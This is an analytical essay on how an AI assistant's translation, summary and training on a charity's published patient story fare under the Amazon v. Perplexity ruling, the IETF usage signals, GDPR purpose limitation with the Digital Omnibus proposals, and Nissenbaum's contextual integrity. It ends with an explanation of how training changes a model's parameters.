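EFF's brief describes how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. When the user gives the Assistant a task, it may send information about that page to Perplexity's servers, which decide the next step and send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. EFF argued that only the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that a contrary rule could let websites forbid password managers and screen readers.

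The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user does the accessing. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case goes back to the district court.

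The ruling is the best legal support for the reader's-tool view, but it is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but thinks Perplexity "might not be out of the woods". In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, predicts that courts will have to examine how much each provider does for its users. If a provider does enough, it will be the one acting, rather than the user, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

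That point matters for the patient's story because Comet requests a page from the reader's own computer, while ChatGPT-User and Claude-User request it from computers that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The fact the Ninth Circuit relied on is therefore missing in their case. The anti-hacking law may have little to do with the charity anyway. EFF cites an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, which found that access "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages.

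The tool view also has a drawback for readers, because it makes them the ones who break a site's terms when an assistant does something the terms forbid. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue those users. Most readers of a charity's website have never looked for its terms or agreed to them.

Sites may find such terms hard to enforce. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven AI agents that operate real browsers, found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The researchers' own method caught all seven, mainly from the way the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A site using such a method would have to avoid turning away disabled people whose equipment makes them type or scroll unusually.

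### Does a pasted link count?

The IETF vocabulary falls between the publisher's view and the reader's. Its `ai-use` category exempts what the user has "directly provided", such as the story's text pasted into the chat. The working group has not yet decided whether "direct" includes pointing to a page "by URL or other means" (Issue 249), so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a reader who pastes only the address.

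There are good reasons to treat a pasted link like pasted text. The reader has chosen the page, and the assistant only saves them from copying it. If links don't count, the charity's refusal stops someone who pastes the address but not someone who pastes the text, though both want the same summary. Having to copy the text would be hardest on people who find copying difficult, such as those using a phone or a screen reader.

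However, links are easy to supply. A company could put a "summarise" button beside every search result and have its software pass the link to the model, and the exemption would then include much of what publishers wanted the category to cover. A narrower rule might count only links that a person typed or pasted, but the provider would have to record where each link came from.

"Other means" could be harder still to interpret. A reader might ask for "the charity's story about the kidney patient", which identifies one page without giving its address. Someone using Comet might already have the story open and ask the Assistant about it. The draft settles neither case. If the reader asks a general question about kidney disease and the assistant picks the story from its search results, the reader hasn't provided the page in any ordinary sense. OpenAI may still fetch it as ChatGPT-User, so the companies'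 idea of a user's request is much wider than the draft's exemption.

### Lost visits

Publishers reply that an assistant differs from a friend in scale. A friend who summarises an article deprives the newspaper of perhaps one visit, while a provider that answers hundreds of millions of people can take away a large part of a site's audience and earn money from the answers. Noble concedes that AI is likely to disrupt many publishers' business "if users rely on AI overviews instead of visiting source websites".

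There is some evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. These adults clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for certain kinds of question, and people who ask those questions may be less likely to click on anything. Still, the gap is large and in the direction publishers fear.

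As Rijo (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, by September 2026 Google had started to pay some publishers for each AI use. This is also a sign that these uses are worth money, though the payments don't measure lost visits.

Pew's figures concern answers that appear before anyone has chosen a page, which is where the reader's-tool argument is weakest. They are weak evidence about a reader who already has the charity's story open and asks for it in French. That reader has already visited the charity's site and had the chance to see the helpline and the donation form. A pasted link is an intermediate case, since the reader may have opened the page first or may have pasted an address from a friend without opening it.

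## The case for purpose limitation, as in European data protection law

The charity decides what happens to the patient's story if publishers set the terms, and the reader decides if the assistant is the reader's tool. European data protection law instead gives people, including the patient, rights over information about them, whoever holds it, and places duties on the organisations that use it. Under one of these duties, purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not process it for an incompatible one.

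The duty protects the person a document describes, not its publisher. It covers only personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. The charity's general leaflets on diet contain none, so purpose limitation would not stop a provider from training on them, whatever notice the charity added. If the patient died, the EU rule would stop covering the story too, though member states can protect the data of dead people under their own laws.

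However, the duty still applies when usage signals are lost. If a reader pastes the story into a chat, the charity's robots.txt doesn't go with it, but the text still contains the patient's name and illness, and the provider that stores the chat still has to comply.

The main argument for purpose limitation is that people can decide sensibly whether to share something only if what they are told about its use stays true. A patient can't follow their story from server to server and object at each one. According to *Compatibility test*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, European regulators wanted to prevent uses that people might find "unexpected, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable".

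### The rule and its test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

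The rule binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household reasons, so the reader who wants the story in French for private use has no duties under it. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means for those activities. The argument that helped Perplexity against Amazon, that the user acts and the assistant is only a tool, is therefore much weaker here. The provider of a consumer assistant decides how long to keep chats and whether to train on them, which makes it a controller for at least those uses.

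Funta and Kohlenz (2026), two legal scholars, point out that the GDPR does not absolutely forbid a change of purpose. An organisation can ask the person for consent or rely on a law that permits the new use. Otherwise it has to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and Article 6(4) lists five things it must consider:

1. any link between the two purposes;
2. the context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
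3. the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive, as health data is;
4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers.

The list is open-ended and the GDPR does not say how much each factor weighs. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave some guidance in *Case C-77/21* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied subscribers' data into a separate database to run tests and fix errors, and then failed to delete it. The court considered whether there was a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one, and what subscribers could expect. It accepted that such a database could be compatible with the original purpose, since fixing errors helped Digi serve the same subscribers. Keeping the database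 after the tests were over broke a separate rule on how long a company may store data.

A company also needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not override. This requirement is separate from purpose limitation. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, explained in its Opinion 03/2013 that a company can't make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it. The opinion interpreted the directive that the GDPR replaced, but it remains the fullest official account of purpose limitation.

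### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. According to *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, it is still under discussion whether researchers must also carry out the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9, which otherwise bans the use of sensitive data.

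An AI company would have difficulty defending training as statistics under the GDPR, even though training adjusts numbers to fit patterns across billions of texts. According to the regulation's preamble, the result of statistical work should be "not personal data, but aggregate data", and nobody may use that result for decisions about a particular person. A census table meets these conditions, but a language model that can complete a sentence about a named patient does not. A model that had retained nothing about any individual might.

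The Working Party wanted organisations to practise "functional separation", which means that data used to find general patterns is not also used to make decisions about the people in it. That is difficult for an AI assistant, because the model that learned from chat logs also answers questions about people.

### How precise a purpose has to be

Purpose limitation would mean little if a company could write "business purposes" in its privacy policy and then use the data however it liked. The Working Party considered "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" too vague unless the company gave more detail. It recommended breaking a general purpose into sub-purposes.

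"Improving our models" seems about as vague as "improving users' experience", but a developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that people will use it for. In its guidance on AI development, the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, proposed a compromise in which developers name the type of model and the capabilities they can foresee, for example a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and classify text. The CNIL does not consider "developing a generative AI model" specific enough.

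This makes the purpose of training fairly clear to a regulator but does little for the patient. The CNIL lists translation and summary as things the finished model can do with any text, so the patient can't learn from the list what anyone may do with this story.

### Training and deployment

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion (EDPB, 2024) distinguishes development, which includes collecting data and training, from deployment, which is everything a company does with the model afterwards. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then deploys it, the Board says regulators should judge case by case whether the two phases have separate purposes and how far the breach in training affects the lawfulness of deployment.

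The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the Board had also left the compatibility of purposes outside the scope of the opinion, along with health and other sensitive data. These two issues matter most for the patient's story.

The opinion mentions excluding sites that use robots.txt or similar files to object to scraping as one measure that can help a developer justify collecting data from the web. The charity's refusal can therefore count in the patient's favour when a regulator weighs the developer's interests against the patient's, even though data protection law gives the charity no claim of its own.

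In October 2025, Germany's data protection authorities issued guidance on systems that use retrieval, aimed at companies and public bodies with their own document collections. The authorities say that putting documents into a searchable store and retrieving them are uses of personal data that need justifying like any other. They add that running the store carefully does not make up for unlawful training by the model's developer. So a provider that hands the story to a model at run time has to justify the retrieval separately from the training, and could get either one right and the other wrong.

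### The test applied to the patient's story

The charity collected the patient's story to publish it and support other patients, and the provider then collected it in a chat to answer the reader. The compatibility test fits best where one organisation reuses its own data, and it is less settled how far a second organisation has to respect the first one's purposes. The CNIL expects developers to run the test on data they collected themselves, but for public datasets compiled by others it mainly asks them to check that the dataset isn't obviously unlawful. The charity's purpose is the stricter standard, and it is the only purpose the patient knew about.

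The French translation is closely linked to that purpose because it brings the story to more of its intended readers. A summary also helps someone learn from the patient's experience, though it may leave out the parts the patient cared about most. Training is much further from the purpose. A provider could argue that training, like Digi's test database, improves the service that produced the chat. But Digi's subscribers benefited from a database without errors, while the patient has no account with the provider and may never use its assistant.

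The relationship between the parties supports the same conclusion. The patient trusted the charity and has had no dealings with the provider. Anyone who puts a story on a public website can expect visitors to use translation software, and many people would now also expect them to use AI summaries. Here the charity's notice is evidence of what the patient was entitled to expect. If the charity showed the patient the words "no AI summaries; no AI training" before publishing, the patient has reason to feel misled by either use. The reader's choice to let the provider train on chats does not change this, because the patient never consented.

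The nature of the data counts against all three uses. The story links a real name to an illness, so Article 9's ban on using health data applies. The ban has an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The patient's decision to appear under a real name may meet that exception, especially if the patient approved the text, but purpose limitation would still apply.

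The two uses differ more in their consequences. A mistranslated diagnosis, or a summary that presents a suspected illness as confirmed, could mislead the reader about the patient, but usually only that reader. A model trained on the page might reveal the patient's name and illness to strangers. The chance may be small for a single page, but the patient would have no practical way to find out, and the provider could not simply delete the story from the model's parameters.

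Safeguards are also easier to apply at run time than in training. The provider can delete the chat after a short period and keep it away from reviewers. Before training, it could replace the patient's name, but anyone could still find the person by searching for a sentence from the published story. It would do better to exclude web page text and pasted text from the training data. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services, so this is possible, though pasted text is harder to recognise.

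The translation passes the test easily. The summary probably passes too, although the charity's notice makes this less certain. Training on the chat log probably fails if the provider makes no effort to remove such stories. The law thus distinguishes training from run-time use, but only the charity's notice distinguishes translation from summary. A patient who objects strongly to summaries would have to use other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to object or the rule that personal data must be accurate.

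### When the provider has declared training from the start

If the provider states in its privacy policy that it collects chats both to answer users and to train its models, it can argue that training was an original purpose and therefore needs no compatibility test.

The weakest point in the case for purpose limitation is that the company that wants to use the data also writes the purpose. The GDPR limits this in some ways, since the purpose must be specific and legitimate and the company still needs a legal ground for training. When the company gets personal data from someone else, as it does when a user pastes a story about a person into an assistant, it must in principle inform that person. But the GDPR waives this duty where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users will say that it can't write to everyone they mention.

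The policy is addressed to the reader, and the patient has no reason to read it. If the question is what the person described could expect, a purpose declared only to the reader should count for little. The wording of the GDPR does not clearly support this, however, because it refers to the purposes the controller specified at collection, and a provider with a clear privacy policy has specified them.

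### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change this part of the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI rules has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states must then negotiate a common text.

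Three of the changes bear on the patient's story:

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's texts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing data for research | Compatible, with safeguards; lawyers dispute whether the Article 6(4) test still applies | Compatible without the test; research may serve commercial interests | Compatible without the test; researchers must work autonomously and independently |
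| Legitimate interest as the ground for AI | Possible, but contested | Written into the GDPR, with an unconditional right to object | Written into the GDPR, with the ordinary right to object |
| Sensitive data that ends up in training sets | Needs an existing Article 9 exception | New exception for leftover data | Narrower exception; the company must remove what it finds or keep it out of outputs |

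In April 2026 the Council's draft rejected the new article on AI altogether, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the article was back, as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a company could develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest without asking for consent, but would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. The Commission had wanted to give people an unconditional right to object (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). The Council's version refers to the existing right in Article 21, which lets a company carry on despite an objection if it has compelling grounds.

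In *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, its founder Max Schrems calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group says the article would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful. That reading is too strong if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen says it does. But noyb is right that Article 21 would apply even if the new article didn't mention it, so mentioning it adds no protection.

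The new article would supply a legal ground, but that would not make an incompatible use compatible. The June version of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also states that relying on legitimate interest leaves the GDPR's other provisions unaffected. So even if the article became law, a provider would still have to pass the five-factor test before training on the reader's chat for a purpose it had not declared.

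The change on research could damage purpose limitation more, because it would remove the compatibility test. In a note of April 2026, the Council of the EU described research as a compatible purpose that needs no further assessment. The effect would depend on what counts as research. The Commission's definition covers work that would "apply existing knowledge in novel ways" and accepts a commercial motive, though the work must also aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that companies could use this definition to bring large-scale AI development under exceptions meant for public-interest science.

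Members of the European Parliament disagree on this point. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes amendments that would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be research, and others that would exclude AI development. One of the two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. The other, Aura Salla, follows the OECD's broader definition of research and development. Wyber, who speaks for researchers and libraries, fears that excluding AI would harm genuine scientists. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, asks lawmakers in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (27 November 2026) to define research by its methods, regardless of how the results are expected to be used. That definition seems workable for the chat log. A university team that studies how patients describe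 an illness, with an ethics review and published results, would qualify. Routine training of the next version of a commercial assistant would be less likely to.

Two details in the Council's June text would help the patient if they stayed in the final law. First, the exception for leftover sensitive data would not cover sensitive data that someone gives to an AI system while using it, such as a story pasted into a chat. Second, the preamble keeps a passage from the Commission's proposal on weighing an AI developer's interests, which mentions "respecting technical indications embedded in a service limiting the use of data". A refusal of training in the charity's robots.txt would plausibly be such an indication, so it would carry some weight in that balance.

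The Council also wants a new rule on pseudonymised data. Cornelißen explains that under this rule, the data would not count as personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind it. A contractor processing the chat log for the provider could not claim this, but an independent company that received the log with the patient's name replaced might. The claim should fail for a story that is still on the charity's website, because a web search would reveal the name.

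### Can the rule work for AI?

Many scholars doubted that purpose limitation suited modern data analysis well before anyone applied it to assistants. The Israeli law professor Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that the GDPR fundamentally conflicts with big data. Analysts find value in large datasets by looking for patterns that nobody predicted, so they can't name the purpose when they collect the data. On this view, Europe loses much of the benefit of such analysis if regulators enforce the rule strictly, and companies will write purposes too broad to restrict anything if they don't.

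Michèle Finck, a legal scholar, and Asia Biega, a computer scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They showed that many systems could work with much less data than they use, contrary to the claim that the technology needs all of it. They attributed much of the difficulty to unclear law and a lack of practical methods. They also acknowledged real trade-offs, since a system that holds less data may serve some groups worse. They proposed steps for companies, regulators and researchers to make the principles workable.

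The two positions are easier to reconcile for an AI assistant than they seem. Zarsky's argument applies quite well to training a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what the model will learn from the patient's story or who will benefit. It doesn't apply to retrieval. When the reader asks for a French version, the purpose is clear from the request, and the provider needs the story only until the task is done. Finck and Biega's approach fits this case well, and a provider that deleted the text afterwards or kept it out of training would lose very little.

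In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier point out that purpose limitation applies to personal data, so its protection can end once a company has anonymised the data or used it to train a model. Someone could train a model on patients' data to help with diagnosis, and the same model could later be used to screen job applicants or set insurance prices. It might contain no information about any of the original patients and still harm other people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would therefore require whoever trains a model to state its purpose, and would forbid using it for anything else.

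The proposal works best for a model with one job. A diagnostic tool has a purpose that a regulator can check, whereas a general assistant has to translate, summarise, write code and do whatever else users ask, so its declared purpose would again be very broad. The proposal also would not settle whether the patient's story should have been used in training. It would mainly help strangers whom the model is later used to judge, including people with the same illness who never told the charity anything.

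## The case for judging uses by context rather than declared purpose

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks privacy should not depend on a purpose the collector chooses. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) criticises the "wild-card character" of such purposes. In 2012 the Obama administration proposed that companies respect the "context" in which people gave them data. Nissenbaum noticed that several companies had taken context to mean their own business model. AT&T wanted to describe its uses in categories as broad as "for marketing purposes".

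Her alternative, contextual integrity, holds that privacy is preserved when information about people flows according to the norms of its context. A context is an area of social life, such as healthcare, education or the family, with its own roles, activities and aims. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that different spheres of life have different rules for distributing goods. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2010) rejects two common definitions of privacy, control over one's information and keeping it from others. A patient loses no privacy by describing symptoms to a doctor, but loses some if the doctor tells the patient's employer.

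### The five parameters

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, the person it is about;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or an exam grade;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent".

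Suppose someone applies for a mortgage and signs a form that lets the bank see their credit report. The credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient and the applicant is the subject. The type of information is whatever the report contains. The transmission principle is the applicant's signed consent, though in other cases it could be a sale, a legal requirement or an exchange in which both sides reveal something.

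The parameters help answer the argument that anyone may use information that is already public. Everybody in a supermarket queue can see what is in a shopper's basket, but a company that records the contents is a different recipient from ten strangers who each glance at them once, even though the information is the same. An AI company makes the same kind of argument when it defends training on the patient's story because the story was on a public website.

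The charity's four cases look like this:

| | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Charity | Reader | Patient | Full story, with name and illness | Open publication, to support other patients |
| Translation | Provider, using the charity's page | Reader | Patient | The same story in French | The reader's request, which the notice permits |
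| Summary | Provider, using the charity's page | Reader | Patient | Main points, as the model selects them | The reader's request, which the notice forbids |
| Training | Reader, whose chat contains the story | Provider, as a developer of models | Patient | The story, the translation and the summary | The reader's chat setting; the notice forbids it |

Translation adds the provider as a sender, though someone who sees the assistant as the reader's tool might not count that as a change. The summary also changes the type of information, because the reader gets only part of the story. Training changes the recipient, and a setting in the reader's account governs the flow instead of the charity's understanding with the patient. The patient remains the subject throughout but takes no part in any of the four flows.

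### Custom, then the aims of the setting

If a flow of information departs from an established norm, Nissenbaum starts by presuming in favour of the norm, because it probably represents a compromise between people with different interests. *Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, also allows for a "lacuna", a flow that no existing norm covers.

Finding that a flow of information breaks a norm, or that no norm covers it, does not settle whether the flow is acceptable. The evaluator next considers who gains and who loses, then whether the result is fair and respects values such as political freedom, and finally whether the flow helps the setting achieve its aims. The last step separates the theory from most accounts of privacy. If patients fear that their doctors will talk, some will lie or stay away, and infections may spread. Medical confidentiality therefore protects the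 public as well as the patient. The same reasoning can work against a patient's privacy, because doctors who report certain diseases to the health authorities also serve the aims of healthcare.

The charity publishes stories to support other patients. A translation serves that aim and fits long-standing custom, as a summary for one reader usually does. But if the charity promised the patient that there would be no AI summaries, the evaluator has to weigh that promise against the needs of, for example, a reader who has relied on summaries since a stroke. That reader probably has the stronger claim, since the charity put the story online to help people like them.

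Training is harder to justify, because the provider gains a slightly better model while the patient bears the risk of exposure. If patients learn that stories they told to help each other end up in commercial products, some will stop telling them or leave out the painful parts, and the site will be less useful to everyone. A hospital would have a better case for training a model on the stories to recognise the illness earlier, perhaps even against some patients' wishes.

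These judgements don't depend on the provider's privacy policy, or entirely on the charity. If the charity took money to change its training signal to "yes", it would still be breaking the understanding on which the patient told the story. This is the theory's main advantage over letting the publisher or the provider write the terms. Like purpose limitation, however, the theory covers only information about people, so it can't help a newspaper that is losing visitors.

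### A norm written out

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), Nissenbaum and three computer scientists expressed part of the theory in a temporal logic, which can state conditions on what happened before a message and what must happen after it. A program can then check a record of messages against a set of norms. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds, while a negative norm permits it only if the condition holds.

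*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extends this work and formalizes the parts of two American laws that govern sharing health and financial information. A message is lawful if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm.

HIPAA, the health law, has a negative norm about psychotherapy notes. In words close to the logic, it reads:

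```
If    A is an organisation that HIPAA covers
and   A sends message M to B
and   M contains psychotherapy notes about patient Q
then  Q must have authorised this before A sent M,
      unless one of the law's exceptions applies
```

This rule specifies all five parameters. A is the sender, B is the recipient, Q is the subject, the notes are the type of information, and Q's authorisation is the transmission principle. The charity's rule could take the same form with a condition on future use, so that a provider may receive the patient's story only if it never trains a model on the story.

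DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses they wrote out, and 12 of the 15 from the financial law, needed little or no auditing for each message. Other clauses are harder for software to check because they depend on someone's purpose or belief. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but a record of messages doesn't show what the hospital suspected.

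### Flows and uses

In this logic, a norm applies when one party sends a message to another. Training on the reader's chat, which "No AI training" forbids, need not involve sending the story to anyone, because it is already on the provider's servers. The HIPAA clause covers "any use or disclosure" of the notes, but the norm above covers only disclosure.

One remedy is to treat purpose as a transmission principle. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) does this in its example of a patient who gives medical data to a doctor "for a medical check up". The provider would then receive the story "to answer this reader", and training on it would break the condition. This fits ordinary life, where people often tell each other things for a particular reason. It works less well for judging a flow when it happens. If the provider starts training on the chat six months later, the original transfer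 turns out to have broken the norm, although nobody could have known that at the time. The provider may also never have accepted the condition, especially if the reader pasted in the story without the notice.

DeYoung and colleagues instead made purpose an explicit part of their logic, because HIPAA permits some disclosures only for purposes such as treatment. They arranged purposes in a hierarchy, in which a blood test can count as part of treatment. But somebody still has to build the hierarchy, and the charity and the provider could easily disagree about whether summarising a story counts as part of reading it.

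The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked on both versions of the logic, urged Nissenbaum to add use as a further parameter. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded" that this might be necessary. She was thinking of company takeovers, where a rule may forbid two companies to exchange data, but one gets the other's data anyway by buying it. A provider that starts training on chats it already holds presents much the same problem.

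Looking at roles may make the extra parameter unnecessary. Nissenbaum describes senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act, and a provider that translates a page for a reader is acting in a different capacity from one that develops its next model. Moving the chat from the log to the training data would then be a flow between two roles in the same company. But almost any new use could count as a flow to a new role, so applying the theory would mean regulating uses and calling them flows.

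Some people would give up on limiting flows and regulate uses alone. Landau (2015) argued that notice and consent no longer work well when organisations collect huge numbers of small pieces of data, and described growing interest in controlling use instead. In *Deregulating Collection*, Nissenbaum (2017) argues that such controls cannot replace limits on collection. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) reports her argument from a lecture, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the power of one person to interfere in another's affairs. A provider that keeps the patient's story and honours its promise not to train still has the power to break that promise. On this argument, blocking the training crawler is better than relying on the newer usage signals.

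### Information that nobody passed on

A summary can contain something the story on the charity's page never states. For example, if the patient describes going to hospital three times a week for dialysis, the model might infer kidney failure and report that diagnosis in the summary.

Nissenbaum discusses such inferences in the 2019 article, where she describes data as a food chain in which companies derive more revealing information from plainer information. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. She rejects the argument, common among companies, that being entitled to the shopping data entitles them to whatever they can work out from it. In her view, the ability to infer something has no bearing on whether it is right to know it. If the norms let a shop learn about a pregnancy only when the customer mentions it, the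 shop may not infer it from her purchases instead. An inference can also be a reason to tighten the rules on the plainer data, as Americans did with Social Security numbers after criminals used them for identity fraud.

Judging by context gives a clear result if a model trained on the story later tells a stranger the patient's name and illness. The provider is the sender, the stranger is the recipient, and the provider can't excuse the flow by calling the output a prediction. The same applies if the model guesses the illness of another person who never told the charity anything.

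The theory is less helpful for judging what training leaves in the model's parameters. Nissenbaum uses "data primitives" for raw signals, such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, that mean little to people until interpreted. Privacy norms are about things people understand, such as doctors and diagnoses, so they don't easily apply to a string of coordinates. She was writing about sensors and online tracking, but a language model's parameters seem similar, since a person reading them would learn nothing about the patient. If the model never revealed the story, the only flow to object to would be the one that put the text in the training data. A patient who doesn't want to be training material would have to object to that flow or rely on a use parameter.

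Nissenbaum proposes, without offering a finished solution, that companies open surprising inferences to inspection, answer for the results and bear the burden of proving that they do no harm.

### Norms for practices a few years old

Norms about what doctors may repeat about a patient developed over centuries, but assistants that summarise web pages have existed for only a few years. Nissenbaum accepts that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Her original method compared a new practice with the older one it disrupted. By 2019 she had met so many practices without a clear predecessor that she allowed evaluators to skip the comparison and consider interests, values and aims directly. This change makes the theory usable for AI assistants, but it also removes the presumption in favour of custom, which is the theory's most definite guidance.

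Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that laws and opinion surveys, which researchers often use to identify norms, cannot substitute for them. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy, and many people may dislike the reporting of infectious diseases although it serves public health. The two researchers reviewed nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models. All nine used some stand-in for norms, and none carried out the ethical evaluation. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, similarly found that studies of how people use technology identify appropriate flows but rarely evaluate them. This gap matters because tests of AI systems, such as *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), can score a system against norms only if somebody has settled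 what the norms are.

A survey could show how many people expect assistants to summarise patients' stories, but not whether patients would keep telling those stories. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts from universities, government and industry should deliberate about new norms, and Nissenbaum wants people who know the particular field to take part. For the charity, that would mean patients and the staff who collect their stories. Such a group would probably work slowly, and a provider could train several models before the group reached a view.

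Critics such as the legal scholar Michael Birnhack and the sociologist James Rule doubt that the theory can give definite answers even then, because people can describe the same setting in different ways. The patient might call it support among people with the same illness, while the provider might call it a software service that improves by learning from its customers. Nissenbaum rules out the provider's description because she defines a context as a social domain, not a business model. She had already warned against treating the internet as mainly commercial in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). But a published story also belongs to publishing, where people repeat and summarise what they read much more freely than in healthcare. Tschantz and Nissenbaum acknowledge in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023) that researchers still need to explain how contexts form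 and what fixes their purposes.

Norms can also change in a company's favour. If assistants summarise every page for ten years, most people will come to expect it, whether or not anyone judged it fair. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who study privacy and technology, argue that relying on norms could further marginalise vulnerable people. Nissenbaum concedes that established practices may simply suit the powerful, and hopes that evaluation will reveal "the tyranny of convention". But under Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure, evaluation begins only when a flow of information breaks a norm or no norm covers it, so training on users' chats would not be evaluated once it had become an established norm.

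## Can training be kept apart from retrieval, summary and translation?

On all four views, training on the patient's story is harder to defend than translating it for one reader. Training a model on a page is technically quite different from placing the page in the model's input. Newer methods blur this difference by adjusting a model to a document while the model answers questions about it. Providers can also place a page in the input and later train on their records of the conversation.

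### Training changes the parameters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In training, software runs the model over a document d and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words that actually came next. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss:

```
θ' = θ − η ∇L(d; θ)
```

θ (theta) stands for the parameters before the step and θ' for those after it. L(d; θ) is the loss on the document d. The gradient, ∇L, measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small number that sets the size of the step.

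Suppose the story includes the sentence "I go to hospital three times a week for dialysis". Before the training step, the model might give "dialysis" a 5% probability of following "for", and afterwards 5.1%. The step changes a great many parameters slightly rather than storing the sentence in one place. The model uses the same parameters for every other request, so the change carries over to requests from people who have never heard of the charity.

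Once a model has trained on a story, the developer can't simply subtract that training step. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one left, so the story influences every later step, and developers usually combine the gradients of many documents in one step. To remove the story with certainty, they would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before that step and train again without the story. Anthropic warns users that switching off training does not remove their data from training runs in progress or from finished models.

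### Translation and summary leave them alone

At run time, θ stays fixed and the document becomes part of the input:

```
y ~ p_θ(y | d, x)
```

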